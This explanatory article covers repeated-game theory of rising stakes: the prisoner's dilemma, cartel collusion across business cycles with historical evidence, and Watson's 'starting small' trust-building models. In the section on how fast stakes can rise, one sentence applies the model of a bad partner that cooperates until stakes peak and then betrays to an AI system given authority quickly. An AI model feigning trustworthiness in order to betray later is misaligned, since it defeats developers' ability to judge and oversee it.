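# Rising stakes and gradualism in sustaining cooperation

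## How changing stakes alter a repeated dilemma

Rising stakes and gradualism are studied in the theory of repeated games, which deals with parties who meet again and again. In these games, self-interested parties can cooperate without a court to enforce their promises, because each knows that if it cheats now, it will lose the other's cooperation later. The simplest models hold the stakes, meaning how much the parties can gain or lose in one meeting, constant forever. In practice, markets boom and shrink, new business partners begin with small orders and go on to large ones, and rival states or firms compete over technologies that grow more valuable every year. Such changes affect both the gain from cheating and the loss that follows it, so they can strengthen cooperation or destroy it. Gradualism means that cooperation, or the stakes that depend on it, rises in steps instead of all at once.

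### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Each of two players cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. A common set of payoffs is 5, 3, 1 and 0:

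| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| A player who cooperates gets | 3 | 0 |
| A player who defects gets | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its current move on the other's past moves. The harshest way to do so is the grim trigger, which means cooperating until either player defects and never cooperating afterwards. John Nash described this strategy in comments on a draft of Flood's report. He noted that when the game has no fixed end, the strategy forms an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

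How well the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.8, ten points are worth eight points now if they come in the next round and 6.4 if they come two rounds away. Players may discount later rounds because they are impatient or because the relationship might end, since a 0.8 chance of another round reduces the expected value of future points in the same way.

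Suppose both players follow the grim trigger and one of them considers defecting. It would get 5 in this round instead of 3. That immediate gain of 2 is the temptation. From the next round on it would get 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 in every round, and the discounted sum of those losses is the value of future cooperation. Cooperation holds if the temptation is no larger than that sum:

2 ≤ 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ)

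This is the incentive condition, and it reduces to δ ≥ 1/2. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff of a lone defector, R the payoff of joint cooperation and P the payoff of joint defection. Here it is 2/4. No other punishment would lower it, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 a round, and the grim trigger already limits a cheater to that. In the model in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026), better-paid strategies spread through a population without any forward-looking calculation. In the limit of long strategies, the same ratio is the discount factor above which some cooperative strategy is stable.

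A threshold of 1/2 is not demanding. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive the same figure for two firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and note that it corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period. Parties who deal with each other every week or month should meet it easily if nothing else changes.

If the discount factor is below 1/2, the players cannot sustain joint cooperation, but with these payoffs they can still take turns, one defecting while the other cooperates. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gives up only 1 point (0 instead of 1) and gets 5 in the next round, so a discount factor of 1/4 is enough. A discount factor above 1/2 makes joint cooperation possible but does not ensure it, because it is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely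 Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many laboratory experiments and found that people cooperate more often when the incentive condition holds, but that the condition does not guarantee cooperation.

### Growth and decline

Now let the stakes vary. Write sₜ for the stakes in round t and multiply all four payoffs of that round by it. The temptation becomes 2sₜ, and the incentive condition, after division by 2, becomes

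sₜ ≤ δsₜ₊₁ + δ²sₜ₊₂ + δ³sₜ₊₃ + …

The inequality has to hold in every round, and the stakes affect it only through how the present round compares with later ones. If every round is worth a thousand times as much, both sides grow a thousandfold and the condition is unchanged. A single permanent increase doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain either. After the increase the players face constant stakes again, and before it they have more to look forward to than they would without it.

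With steady growth, each round is worth G times the one before. The terms on the right are then sₜ multiplied by δG, (δG)² and so on, as if the stakes were flat and the players had a discount factor of δG. The condition becomes δG ≥ 1/2. (If δG reaches 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the condition holds for any temptation.) Players with δ = 0.45 cannot sustain joint cooperation at flat stakes, because the future is worth 1.64 points to them against a temptation of 2. If the stakes grow by 20% a round, the same players have an effective discount factor of 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54. The future is then worth 2.35 for every 2 points of temptation, and joint cooperation works. Players with δ = 0.55 can cooperate at flat stakes, but not if the stakes shrink by 10% a round, because their effective discount factor falls to 0.495.

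Ivaldi and colleagues obtain this result for markets, where demand growing at a rate g changes the effective discount factor from δ to (1 + g)δ. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) describes the same effect in models of relationships whose stakes rise over time, such as those of the economist Joel Watson. The rising stakes make the future matter more, which gives impatient players more reason to cooperate.

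The benefit depends on growth that lasts and on partners who remain. If the players with δ = 0.45 know that growth will stop, joint cooperation fails by the time the stakes level off, and cooperation in earlier rounds loses whatever support it drew from the prospect of later cooperation. Growth by itself helps cooperation, but fast-growing fields also tend to bring risks of entry and displacement. Ivaldi and colleagues note that competition authorities often consider collusion harder in a growing market, contrary to their own result. They attribute the difference to entry, because their result holds the number of firms fixed, while in practice new firms may find it easier to enter an expanding market. They also consider an outside innovator who drives the existing firms out of business with probability ρ in each period, which multiplies the discount factor by 1 − ρ. With the numbers above,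 a 10% risk of displacement per round lowers the growth-adjusted discount factor from 0.54 to 0.486 and cancels the benefit of 20% growth.

### A temporary spike

A temporary rise in stakes has a different effect. Suppose the stakes are 1 in every round except one, in which they are s. At δ = 0.8, the value of future cooperation at normal stakes is 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8, while the temptation in the exceptional round is 2s. Joint cooperation therefore fails in that round if s is greater than 4. The higher stakes increase the temptation but not the punishment, which comes in later rounds at normal stakes, and cartels face the same problem in booms.

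The damage need not spread to other rounds. If both players see a tenfold spike coming, they can agree not to treat defection in that round as a breach and to resume cooperation afterwards. In the round before the spike, the future gains from cooperation, excluding the spike, are 2 × (0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 6.4, well above the temptation of 2. So cooperation can hold until the spike and start again after it. The players still lose the gains from the most valuable round, and they need a more flexible understanding than grim trigger, under which a single defection ends cooperation for good. A surprise spike is more dangerous because they may have no such understanding in place.

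### A known last round

Cooperation cannot be sustained when both players know in advance which round is the last. In that round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. In the round before, both know that the other will defect next time whatever happens now, so neither gains by cooperating and both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and they call the resulting loss of early cooperation unravelling. This happens even if the players are perfectly patient (δ = 1). Growing stakes do not prevent it either, because however large the later rounds are, the players will not cooperate in them, so a cheater has nothing to lose.

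People do not behave like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. Nash had already remarked that nobody reasons backwards through a hundred moves. The argument also requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, and to keep believing this even after a long run of cooperation that the theory rules out. A small doubt about any of this can restore cooperation for most of the game, and so can doubt about when the game will end. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, studies players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end, and shows that cooperation can survive even when the two deadlines are strongly correlated. A common end therefore undermines cooperation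 only if the players also have common knowledge of it.

Players who do share that knowledge can place something of value after the last round. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which defecting against a cooperator brings 5 instead of 2. Both players start by paying into a joint bank account that will hold 8 points when the game ends. They then simultaneously announce how to divide it, and collect only if their announcements match. An even split of 4 each is one stable outcome, and another gives everything to one player, so a player who cheats in the last round to gain 3 can lose 4. In a long game the initial deposit is tiny because it grows with interest. They suggest that the gold watch a firm gives a retiring employee may serve a similar purpose. According to *Refundable Deposits* (2026), which also restores cooperation in games of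 fixed length, two or three rounds are enough for most prisoner's dilemmas, provided that the discount factor would support cooperation in the endless game.

### Temptation that outgrows the gains

The philosophers Becker and Cudd observed that cooperation can unravel without a last round if the players foresee a stage from which the future no longer outweighs the benefit of defecting. They had in mind a relationship that becomes less and less likely to continue. Cooperation also unravels in a relationship that is certain to continue, and in which cooperation becomes more valuable every round, if the temptation to defect grows even faster.

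In the growth examples above, all payoffs rose in proportion. Let them now rise at different speeds, with δ = 0.8 and the opening round counted as period 0. Joint defection always pays 1. Joint cooperation pays 2 × 1.1ᵗ more than that, so the gains from cooperating grow by 10% a period. A lone defector gets 2 × 1.2ᵗ more than joint cooperation pays, so the temptation grows by 20%. Since the gains grow, the future carries an effective discount factor of 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, and if cooperation lasted for ever it would be worth 0.88/0.12 = 7.33 times the current period's gain. With flat stakes that multiple would be only 4. The players start with a wide margin of safety, which the temptation slowly uses up:

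| Period | Gain from cooperating in that period | Temptation | Value of future cooperation, if it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 12.4 | 38.0 |
| 22 | 16.3 | 110.4 | 119.4 |
| 23 | 17.9 | 132.5 | 131.3 |
| 32 | 42.2 | 683.6 | 309.7 |

Joint cooperation fails from period 23.

The outcome also depends on the lone cooperator's payoff, which has not yet been set. If it stayed at 0 while the temptation rose, then from period 4 the players would earn more together by taking turns than by both cooperating, and taking turns would survive. The usual way to exclude this is to require R to be at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. Here, the lone cooperator's payoff therefore falls as the temptation rises, and equals 2 × 1.1ᵗ − 2 × 1.2ᵗ. It begins at 0, which completes the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The lone defector's and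 lone cooperator's payoffs always add up to one point less than the two players' combined payoff from joint cooperation.

It follows that both players must defect from some finite date onwards. In period 32, a player who cooperates gives up 684 points if the other cooperates and 642 if the other defects. The most that both players together could still gain from cooperation in all later periods has a discounted value of 619. Since each player can guarantee at least 1 per period, neither can gain more than this total. Even the whole total is less than the sacrifice in either case, and the gap widens in each later period. Both players therefore defect from period 32 onwards, whatever happened before. They also defect in period 31, because there is no future cooperation to protect. The same reasoning applies to period 30 and each earlier period, back to period 0. The temptation to defect in period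 0 is 2 points and future cooperation seemed to be worth 14.7, but all of that value depended on cooperation in periods when neither player would have cooperated.

Benoît and Krishna prove the corresponding result for a discount factor that falls towards zero. A player who does anything other than defect gives up at least some fixed amount in that round. After some date, future payoffs are worth too little to make up for this loss, so both players defect, and by backward induction they also defect in all earlier rounds. Benoît and Krishna also show that a small change in payoffs can determine whether cooperation lasts. In one of their examples, the game never ends and the discount factor falls slowly towards 1/2 without reaching it. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If a lone defector gets 4, the threshold for cooperation is (4 − 2)/4 = 1/2. The discount factor stays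 above it, so cooperation can last. If a lone defector gets 5, the threshold is 3/5. The discount factor eventually drops below that, so the players defect in every round, however patient they are at the start.

The doubts about backward induction are stronger here. A contract may specify the last round, but in the numerical example the players must forecast two growth rates over 32 periods, and each must trust that the other has made the same forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection against Becker and Cudd. The failure of joint cooperation in period 23 requires much weaker assumptions, since each player need only compare its own temptation with its own future payoffs when that period arrives. This failure is therefore a safer guide to what real parties would do than the collapse of the first rounds, which depends on foresight that few of them have.

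The conclusion also depends on players having to choose between full cooperation and none. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied discount factors that fall to zero and found the exact condition under which some cooperation survives. When players can choose any degree of cooperation, some can survive if the discount factor falls slowly enough, and even halving every round is slow enough. This is because, in smooth games, a tenth of full cooperation brings roughly a tenth of the gain but only about a hundredth of the temptation to defect. Players can therefore sustain some cooperation in every round by cooperating a little less each time as the future loses weight. If temptation varied with the square of cooperation in the numerical example, the players could cut their cooperation by a twelfth each period. Gain and temptation would then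 grow at the same rate, under 1% a period, and a reduced form of cooperation would last for ever.

The temptation to defect may also shrink over time, as in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002), where players find defection less attractive the longer they have cooperated. Late in the game, such players no longer want to defect, even though the game is about to end. The threat to stop cooperating can therefore deter defection in the early rounds, and backward induction supports cooperation from the first round on.

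### Stakes that the parties choose

In all these examples the stakes were set from outside, and both players knew everything about each other. Parties who can set the stakes themselves have two separate reasons to raise them in steps. First, a party unsure whether its partner would ever cooperate for long can start with low stakes and raise them as it learns from the partner's conduct. Second, even parties who know each other perfectly well may be unable to enforce a large exchange all at once. At δ = 0.8, for example, cooperation fails if the tenfold spike comes in a single round, but if the parties divide it into four instalments of 2.5, each stays within the limit of four.

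## Cartels that break down when demand is high

Firms that collude on prices do not set the stakes, because the profit they can share depends on how much their customers want to buy. A passing surge in demand therefore raises the stakes temporarily. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) argued in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* that collusion is harder to sustain in booms, whereas industrial economists had traditionally expected price wars in recessions, when firms are short of customers. Their theory, published as an article in 1986, became the starting point for later work on how cartels respond to changing demand.

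### Rotemberg and Saloner's model

An industry has N identical firms that make the same product at a constant cost per unit. At the start of each period, all the firms learn how strong demand is. They then set their prices simultaneously, and the firm with the lowest price can serve the whole market. Afterwards, every firm sees what the others charged. Demand in one period is independent of demand in the next.

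If all N firms charge the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, each gets an equal share of that profit. A firm that charges slightly less takes almost all of it. Its temptation is therefore N − 1 times its normal share, and it grows with demand. The other firms respond by cutting their prices to cost for ever, so the cheater earns nothing from then on. It loses its share of average future profits, which is the same whether it cheats in a boom or in a slump. If demand is strong enough, the temptation exceeds this loss and the monopoly price is no longer sustainable.

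Suppose two firms have a discount factor of 0.55 and split a monopoly profit equally. The total profit is 10 in a boom and 4 in a slump, and the two are equally likely. A firm that undercuts the other gains 5 in a boom (10 instead of 5) and 2 in a slump (4 instead of 2). If the firms always charged the monopoly price, each would earn 3.5 per period on average, and the value of future cooperation would be 3.5 × 0.55/0.45 ≈ 4.28. That is enough to prevent cheating in a slump but not in a boom.

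The firms can solve the problem by settling for a smaller joint profit, x, in booms. This reduces the temptation to x/2. It also reduces the value of future cooperation, because later booms will bring only x as well. The incentive condition in a boom is

x/2 ≤ (0.55/0.45) × ½ × (x/2 + 2)

and it holds for any x up to 6.29. The cartel therefore earns the full 4 in slumps but only about 6.3 of the possible 10 in booms.

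The firms have to lower their price to reduce their profits. Suppose production costs nothing and customers buy 4 − p units in a slump at price p. The monopoly price is then 2. If a boom brings two and a half times as many customers of the same kind, the monopoly price is still 2, but the firms have to lower their price to about 0.78 to remove the temptation to undercut each other. Rotemberg and Saloner show that in their basic model, the price always falls further as demand grows beyond the critical level.

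No price war takes place in this equilibrium, despite the paper's title. No firm cheats or punishes another. The firms lower their prices together in the boom because a higher price would tempt one of them to cheat, and they still earn more than in the slump. If they could choose only between the monopoly price and open competition, they would earn nothing in booms. The value of future cooperation would then fall to 1.22, which is less than the temptation of 2 in a slump, so collusion would fail in slumps too. These two firms can collude fully in every period if the discount factor is at least 0.59, and they cannot collude at all if it is below 0.5. Between those figures, they can collude only because they can lower their prices by degrees.

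Rotemberg and Saloner think the all-or-nothing version is plausible because it is simpler for firms to follow. In that version, prices drop sharply to cost when demand passes the critical level, which looks much more like a price war.

The prediction also depends on how much business a cheater can take. If unit costs rise with output, an undercutting firm may not want to serve the whole market. In a numerical example of this case, Rotemberg and Saloner find that the price falls once demand passes the critical level but rises again in the strongest booms. If firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, strong demand does not always increase the temptation to cheat. It does in their example with linear demand, but the cartel's price still rises in a boom, though by less than the monopoly price would.

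### When firms can foresee demand

Real booms often last for several periods, and firms can see some changes in demand coming. The two-firm example shows how much this matters. Keep the profits and the discount factor as before, and let booms still make up half of all periods, but change the probability that the current state of demand continues into the next period:

| Probability that a boom or slump continues | Joint profit that the firms can sustain in a boom |
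|---|---|
| 0 (booms and slumps alternate) | 5.6 |
| 0.5 (independent demand) | 6.3 |
| 0.7 | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 10 |

When booms tend to last, a firm that cheats in one also gives up its share of the profits from the good periods likely to follow. If a boom continues with probability 0.8, this loss is just enough to sustain the monopoly price all the time.

Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let demand rise and fall in a cycle. They found that the temptation to cheat is greatest in booms, but that firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, because they have less future profit to lose. They also found that, at the same level of demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. Suppose the two firms know that demand always alternates between two boom periods and two slump periods. They can then sustain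 a joint profit of 5.9 in the first boom period but only 5.4 in the second, although demand is the same in both. In a smoother cycle, collusion is hardest after the peak, when demand and the temptation to cheat have hardly fallen but the worst periods are approaching.

Rotemberg and Saloner's result can hold even when demand is persistent. Kandori (1991), in *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms*, showed that prices still move in the opposite direction to demand if the discount factor and the number of firms satisfy a certain relationship. A summary on an economics blog, *Kandori (1991)* (2005), describes two such cases. In one, the discount factor is only just above (N − 1)/N, the minimum for any collusion. The firms then earn about the monopoly profit of the worst slump in every period, so whether a boom will last makes no difference to them. For example, with two firms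 and a discount factor of 0.51, joint profit under independent demand is 4 in a slump and 4.3 in a boom. In the other case, there are many extremely patient firms. They care mainly about profits in the distant future, which are hard to predict from today's demand.

Bagwell and Staiger (1997), in *Collusion Over the Business Cycle*, distinguished lasting booms from brief ones. In their model, demand alternates at random between phases of fast and slow growth. If fast growth tends to continue, the highest prices a cartel can sustain are at least as high in booms as in recessions. If fast growth tends to give way to slow growth, those prices are no higher in booms than in recessions. They interpret Rotemberg and Saloner's findings as applying to temporary demand shocks within a phase. A cartel may therefore be able to charge more during a long expansion but still have to cut its price in a month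 when demand is exceptionally high.

In all of these models, a cheater can expand and the other firms can punish it without limit, which firms with limited capacity cannot do. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* shows that small capacities can reverse Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction and make collusion harder while demand is rising. When demand is strong and no firm can produce much more, every firm still earns decent profits in a price war. Growing demand therefore makes the punishment for cheating milder, even though it also makes collusion more profitable.

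### Growing markets and new firms

Rotemberg and Saloner's argument doesn't apply to a steadily growing market, because it requires demand to be high compared with future demand. In a growing market, demand is higher than ever before but still lower than it will be. They note in their conclusion that if firms knew future demand would also be high, the threat of losing those profits might be enough to make them collude now. With growth of 15% a period, for example, the two firms' discount factor of 0.55 works like one of 0.63 without growth.

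*Boom, bust, and collusion* (Fruits 2019) discusses a working paper by Hashmat Khan and Matthew Strathearn that reaches a similar conclusion. In their model, collusion is more common while demand is rising, so authorities discover more cartels in booms. The number of antitrust cases is a weak test of the model because it also depends on how hard authorities look for cartels.

Growth also attracts new firms, and each additional firm makes collusion harder. With N equal firms and flat demand, collusion requires a discount factor of at least (N − 1)/N, because a cheater captures everyone else's share while the firms divide future profits among more members. A third firm raises the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3. The two firms with a growth-adjusted discount factor of 0.63 can collude, but if their profits attract a third firm, the three can't collude unless growth exceeds 21% a period. If the two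 firms know when the third will arrive, and know that collusion will then end, collusion unravels before that date too.

The historical record supports this concern about entry. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. The cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. They failed most often because of entry and disputes over how to divide the gains, and entry became more likely over time as outsiders responded to the high prices. Cartels that could adjust their agreements to changing conditions were more likely to survive, which fits the advantage of flexible prices in the two-firm example. However, the sample is not random, since many of the cartels are known only because authorities prosecuted them.

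### Evidence from cement, cars and manufacturing

Rotemberg and Saloner began with industries that economists had cited as examples of price wars in recessions, including cement. Using annual American data from 1947 to 1981, they found that the real price of cement tended to fall when the economy grew faster. Each extra percentage point of economic growth was associated with cement price growth that was roughly half a point to one point lower. The price rose in the recession of 1954 and fell in the boom of 1955. They acknowledged that their regressions left out other influences, such as the capacity of cement plants.

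The second case was the American car industry. Production rose by 45% in 1955 and fell by 44% the next year. The economist Bresnahan had found that a model of competition best explained prices in 1955, while a model of collusion fitted 1954 and 1956. This matches the all-or-nothing version of the theory, although a single boom year could have been unusual for other reasons.

Rotemberg and Saloner also compared 20 manufacturing industries. In seven of the ten more concentrated ones, wages rose relative to the industry's product prices when employment rose above its trend. This happened in only three of the ten less concentrated industries. They took this as a sign that industries with few large firms cut prices relative to costs when demand is strong. The difference is suggestive at best with so few industries, and a test designed for small samples gave only 91% confidence in it.

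*Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, which studies a larger set of American manufacturing industries, finds mixed support for the theory. As the theory predicts, prices moved more strongly against the business cycle in industries with high profit margins. But the largest price declines in concentrated industries showed little sign of price wars in booms or recessions. This is what one would expect if firms lower their prices slightly in booms and rarely abandon collusion altogether.

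### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It was legal at the time, and it set official rates and market shares. Its main competitors were ships on the Great Lakes, which could not sail in winter, so the railroads could expect strong demand while the lakes were frozen and weaker demand once they reopened. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the cartel had switched between collusion and competition. How often the cartel broke down is uncertain. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reports that the cartel held in 203 of the 328 weeks according to contemporary accounts, and in 246 according to Porter's statistical estimate.

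Rotemberg and Saloner argued that the price wars came when demand was high. In the worst years, 1881, 1884 and 1885, the railroads carried between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels of wheat from Chicago to New York, compared with at most 4.1 million in any other year. Price cuts alone could have caused that increase, so Rotemberg and Saloner also looked at what drove demand. One possible source was the closure of the lake route, which between April and December was closed longest in 1881 and 1885. It was closed for 58 days in both 1883 and 1884, but only 1884 had a price war. They explained this by the harvest, which was 12% smaller in 1883. But their own figures put the smallest harvest of the period in 1881, when there was a price war. With seven annual observations and two possible sources of high demand, it is easy to find an explanation for every year.

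A rival theory, by Edward Green and Robert Porter, assumes that firms may not see each other's secret discounts, so a firm whose sales drop cannot tell whether a competitor has cheated or demand has weakened. To deter cheating, the firms have to respond to every such drop with a temporary price war, even if nobody has cheated. Price wars should therefore follow unexpected falls in demand. They help sustain the cartel, whereas in Rotemberg and Saloner's main model they never occur.

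Ellison's *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994) tested both theories on the railroad data and found some support for Green and Porter's. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, his results indicated that random demand shocks had triggered the price wars, while seasonal cycles had no noticeable effect on pricing in general. He also looked for signs of cheating in individual railroads' market shares, but found little evidence that such signs had set off price wars.

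Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, did find an effect of foreseeable demand. In winter, the cartel lowered its official rates as the reopening of the lakes came closer. This agrees with Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction, because the railroads had less and less future profit to protect. Another possible explanation is that merchants who could wait a few weeks for a ship were in a better position to bargain with the railroads.

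Mariuzzo and Walsh used grain prices in Chicago and New York, including prices for future delivery, to separate the changes that traders expected from those that surprised them. At the same level of current demand, the railroads' markups were higher when demand was expected to grow and lower when it was expected to fall. The cartel broke down after unexpected movements in New York grain prices. Mariuzzo and Walsh agree with Ellison about what caused the breakdowns but disagree about whether seasonal demand affected prices.

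### Retail gasoline

Gasoline allows a more direct test of whether future profits matter, because many cities can be compared over the same months. Borenstein and Shepard (1996), in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, studied 43 American cities over 72 months. They found that, for the same current demand and costs, retail margins were higher when stations could expect demand to increase the next month. In an earlier version with 59 cities, Borenstein and Shepard (1993) estimated that a 10% increase in expected demand raised current margins by about 3.7%. An expected 10% increase in the wholesale price, which would reduce future profits, lowered current margins by about the same amount.

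These results fit Haltiwanger and Harrington's model and contradict the simplest view of a cartel, in which only current conditions determine the price. They do not refute Rotemberg and Saloner's model, which is about changes in current demand, because the analysis holds current demand constant. They also do not prove that the stations were colluding, since the evidence comes from price patterns rather than a known agreement. Borenstein and Shepard did find that the pattern did not fit one alternative explanation, that stations were managing their fuel stocks in anticipation of price changes.

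## Partners who start small because they do not know each other

Cartels cannot control demand, but parties that are new to each other can often choose their stakes. A buyer can place a trial order before a large one, and an employer can give a new worker minor tasks before important ones. They usually start small because they are unsure of the other side. Watson developed a theory of such relationships in *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) and extended it in *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). According to this theory, two trustworthy partners can build up to full cooperation even if each believes that the other is almost certainly a cheat. But the stakes must not rise too fast, because a partner who means to cheat will wait until there is more to take.

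### Two partners of unknown type

In Watson's model, each partner knows its own type but not the other's. A good type is willing to cooperate indefinitely with another good type, while a bad type will eventually betray any partner. The partners jointly set in advance the level of the stakes over time, and each decides independently at every moment whether to cooperate or betray.

As a numerical example, let α be the current stakes as a share of the highest possible stakes. Each partner earns zα a year from cooperation, while a partner who betrays the other collects xα at once and ends the relationship. Both discount the future at a rate r, where 10% a year corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9 from one year to the next. At constant stakes, permanent cooperation is worth zα/r, so a partner is willing to cooperate permanently only if x is at most z/r, which is the incentive condition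 again. With z = 1 and r = 10%, this limit is 10. Suppose that good types have an x of 5 and bad types an x of 20.

Suppose also that the victim of a betrayal loses 20α, and that neither partner gains or loses if both betray at the same time. If the partners begin at full stakes and stay there, bad types betray immediately. A good type who thinks the other is good with probability q expects 10q − 20(1 − q) from cooperating and 5q from betraying, so it cooperates only if q is at least 80%.

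At 1% of full stakes, a betrayed partner loses only 0.2 instead of 20. But if the stakes stay at 1%, the benefits of cooperation are also a hundred times smaller, so good types still need to be 80% sure that their partner is good too. Low stakes help only if the partners can look forward to higher ones after a good start, which is a problem because bad types look forward to them as well.

### The speed limit

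Suppose a bad type can betray its partner now or in a year. For each unit of current stakes, waiting earns it 1 from another year of cooperation but delays the gain of 20 from betrayal, which loses it 2 at a discount rate of 10%. If the stakes are flat, it betrays now. If they grow by 5% over the year, the gain from betrayal grows by 1, which makes up the difference.

More generally, let α′ be the yearly increase in the stakes. A bad type prefers to betray now if the cost of delay is at least as large as the gains from waiting:

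rxα ≥ zα + xα′, or α′/α ≤ r − z/x

This is the maximum rate at which partners can build trust. In the example it is 0.10 − 1/20, or 5% a year. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, derive the same expression, with z set to 1, for a model in which only one side can betray the other.

If the stakes grow more slowly than this, bad types betray as early as they can, when the damage is small, but faster growth leads them to wait and look trustworthy. Suppose the stakes start at 20% of their maximum and grow by 10% a year, reaching it after 16 years. A bad type could gain 4 by betraying now, but cooperating until the stakes reach their maximum and then betraying is worth 7.2 today. Its partner then loses 20 instead of 4. The 16 years of good conduct were no evidence of good faith, because both types would have behaved the same way. The same problem can arise with an AI system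 whose developers extend its authority quickly.

As in the repeated dilemma, lasting growth would support cooperation, because this bad type would never betray its partner if the stakes grew by more than 5% a year for ever. Temporary growth only postpones the betrayal until the stakes are high.

The limit on how fast the stakes can rise also depends on how strongly the bad type is tempted. It is 6.7% a year when x is 30 and 1.7% when x is 12. The partners who gain the most from cheating are the easiest to expose, because they lose the most by waiting. Those who are only slightly untrustworthy will wait to cheat unless the stakes barely rise.

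Sobel (1985) studied how people build a reputation for reliability and when they gain by exploiting it. In his loan model, as Hua and Watson describe it, a lender decides how much to lend to a borrower who may be a friend or an enemy, and the loans grow gradually. In another of his models, a decision maker relies on an adviser for information, and the importance of each decision is random. An adviser with bad motives then has reason to be accurate about minor matters and save the lie for an important one.

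The speed limit of r − z/x leaves out the risk of being betrayed first. If the other partner may also be a bad type, waiting is more dangerous, because the other may strike in the meantime. Suppose this happens at a rate of h a year and costs the victim cα. The limit then becomes

r − z/x + h(1 + c/x)

With h at 10% a year and c at 20, it rises from 5% to 25%. This agrees with Watson's finding that stakes rise and types separate faster when both partners have doubts than when only one does. The benefit is temporary because the risk disappears once the bad types have left.

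### Cooperation between pessimists

Suppose each partner thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is good. At constant stakes, they would need to be 80% sure. Instead, they agree to start with a single test at 4% of full stakes. If both cooperate, the stakes jump to 20% and then grow by 5% a year, reaching the maximum after 32 years.

A bad type that betrays in the test has a 20% chance of meeting a good partner and taking 0.8, so it expects to gain 0.16. If it cooperates in the test, it has an 80% chance of being betrayed and losing 0.8, an expected loss of 0.64. It also has a 20% chance of reaching the next stage, where it can take 4, an expected gain of 0.8. The net expected gain from cooperating is therefore also 0.16, so the bad type gains nothing by waiting, even though the stakes increase fivefold after the test.

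A good type that cooperates in the test runs the same risk, but if its partner is also good, it gains a lasting relationship worth 3.6. Weighted by the probability that its partner is good, that relationship is worth 0.72. The good type's expected net gain is 0.08 if it cooperates in the test and 0.04 if it betrays, so it cooperates.

The same plan works for any q if the test uses a share q² of full stakes and the stakes then rise to q. A good type expects 10q³ from cooperating in the test and 5q³ from betraying. *Starting Small and Commitment* proves more generally that good types can establish cooperation however pessimistic they are at first. It also finds that in the efficient equilibria, where no change of plan could benefit one type without hurting another, the partners generally start small and the types separate quickly.

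The result matters less in practice when the partners are very pessimistic. If each gives the other a 1% chance of being good, they test each other at a ten-thousandth of full stakes and the expected gain is 0.00001, compared with 10 for full cooperation between known good types. The effort of a single meeting could easily outweigh that gain.

### When the partners can change the plan

In the example, partners who both pass the test know that they are both good. They would both prefer to go to full stakes at once, but the plan makes them wait 32 years. If bad types expected partners to skip the wait, cooperating in the test would give a bad type a 20% chance of taking 20, for a net gain of 3.36 instead of 0.16. Bad types would therefore pass the test too, and it would no longer distinguish them from good types. The plan works only if partners can commit to keeping the stakes low after they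 have stopped doubting each other.

Watson's 1999 paper examines the case where the partners cannot make that commitment. A strong condition on renegotiation then selects a single equilibrium. The partners still start small, but the types separate more slowly than in the efficient equilibria.

Hua and Watson explain the reason with a simpler relationship. A principal, such as a manager, sets the stakes in each period, and an agent, such as an employee, then cooperates or betrays. The principal does not know how much the agent would gain from betrayal. At any point the principal can propose a different plan for the rest of the relationship, and the two will follow it if it fits the agent's incentives.

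Such a principal may want to jump ahead to higher stakes. If all bad agents betray in the first period, any agent who remains must be good, and the principal has no reason to keep the stakes low. The principal may also want to stall. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, 38% of agents are good, and the bad ones all wait to betray until the stakes reach their maximum in the thirtieth period. As that period approaches, the principal expects the bad agents to betray and would rather repeat the previous period, in which every type cooperates.

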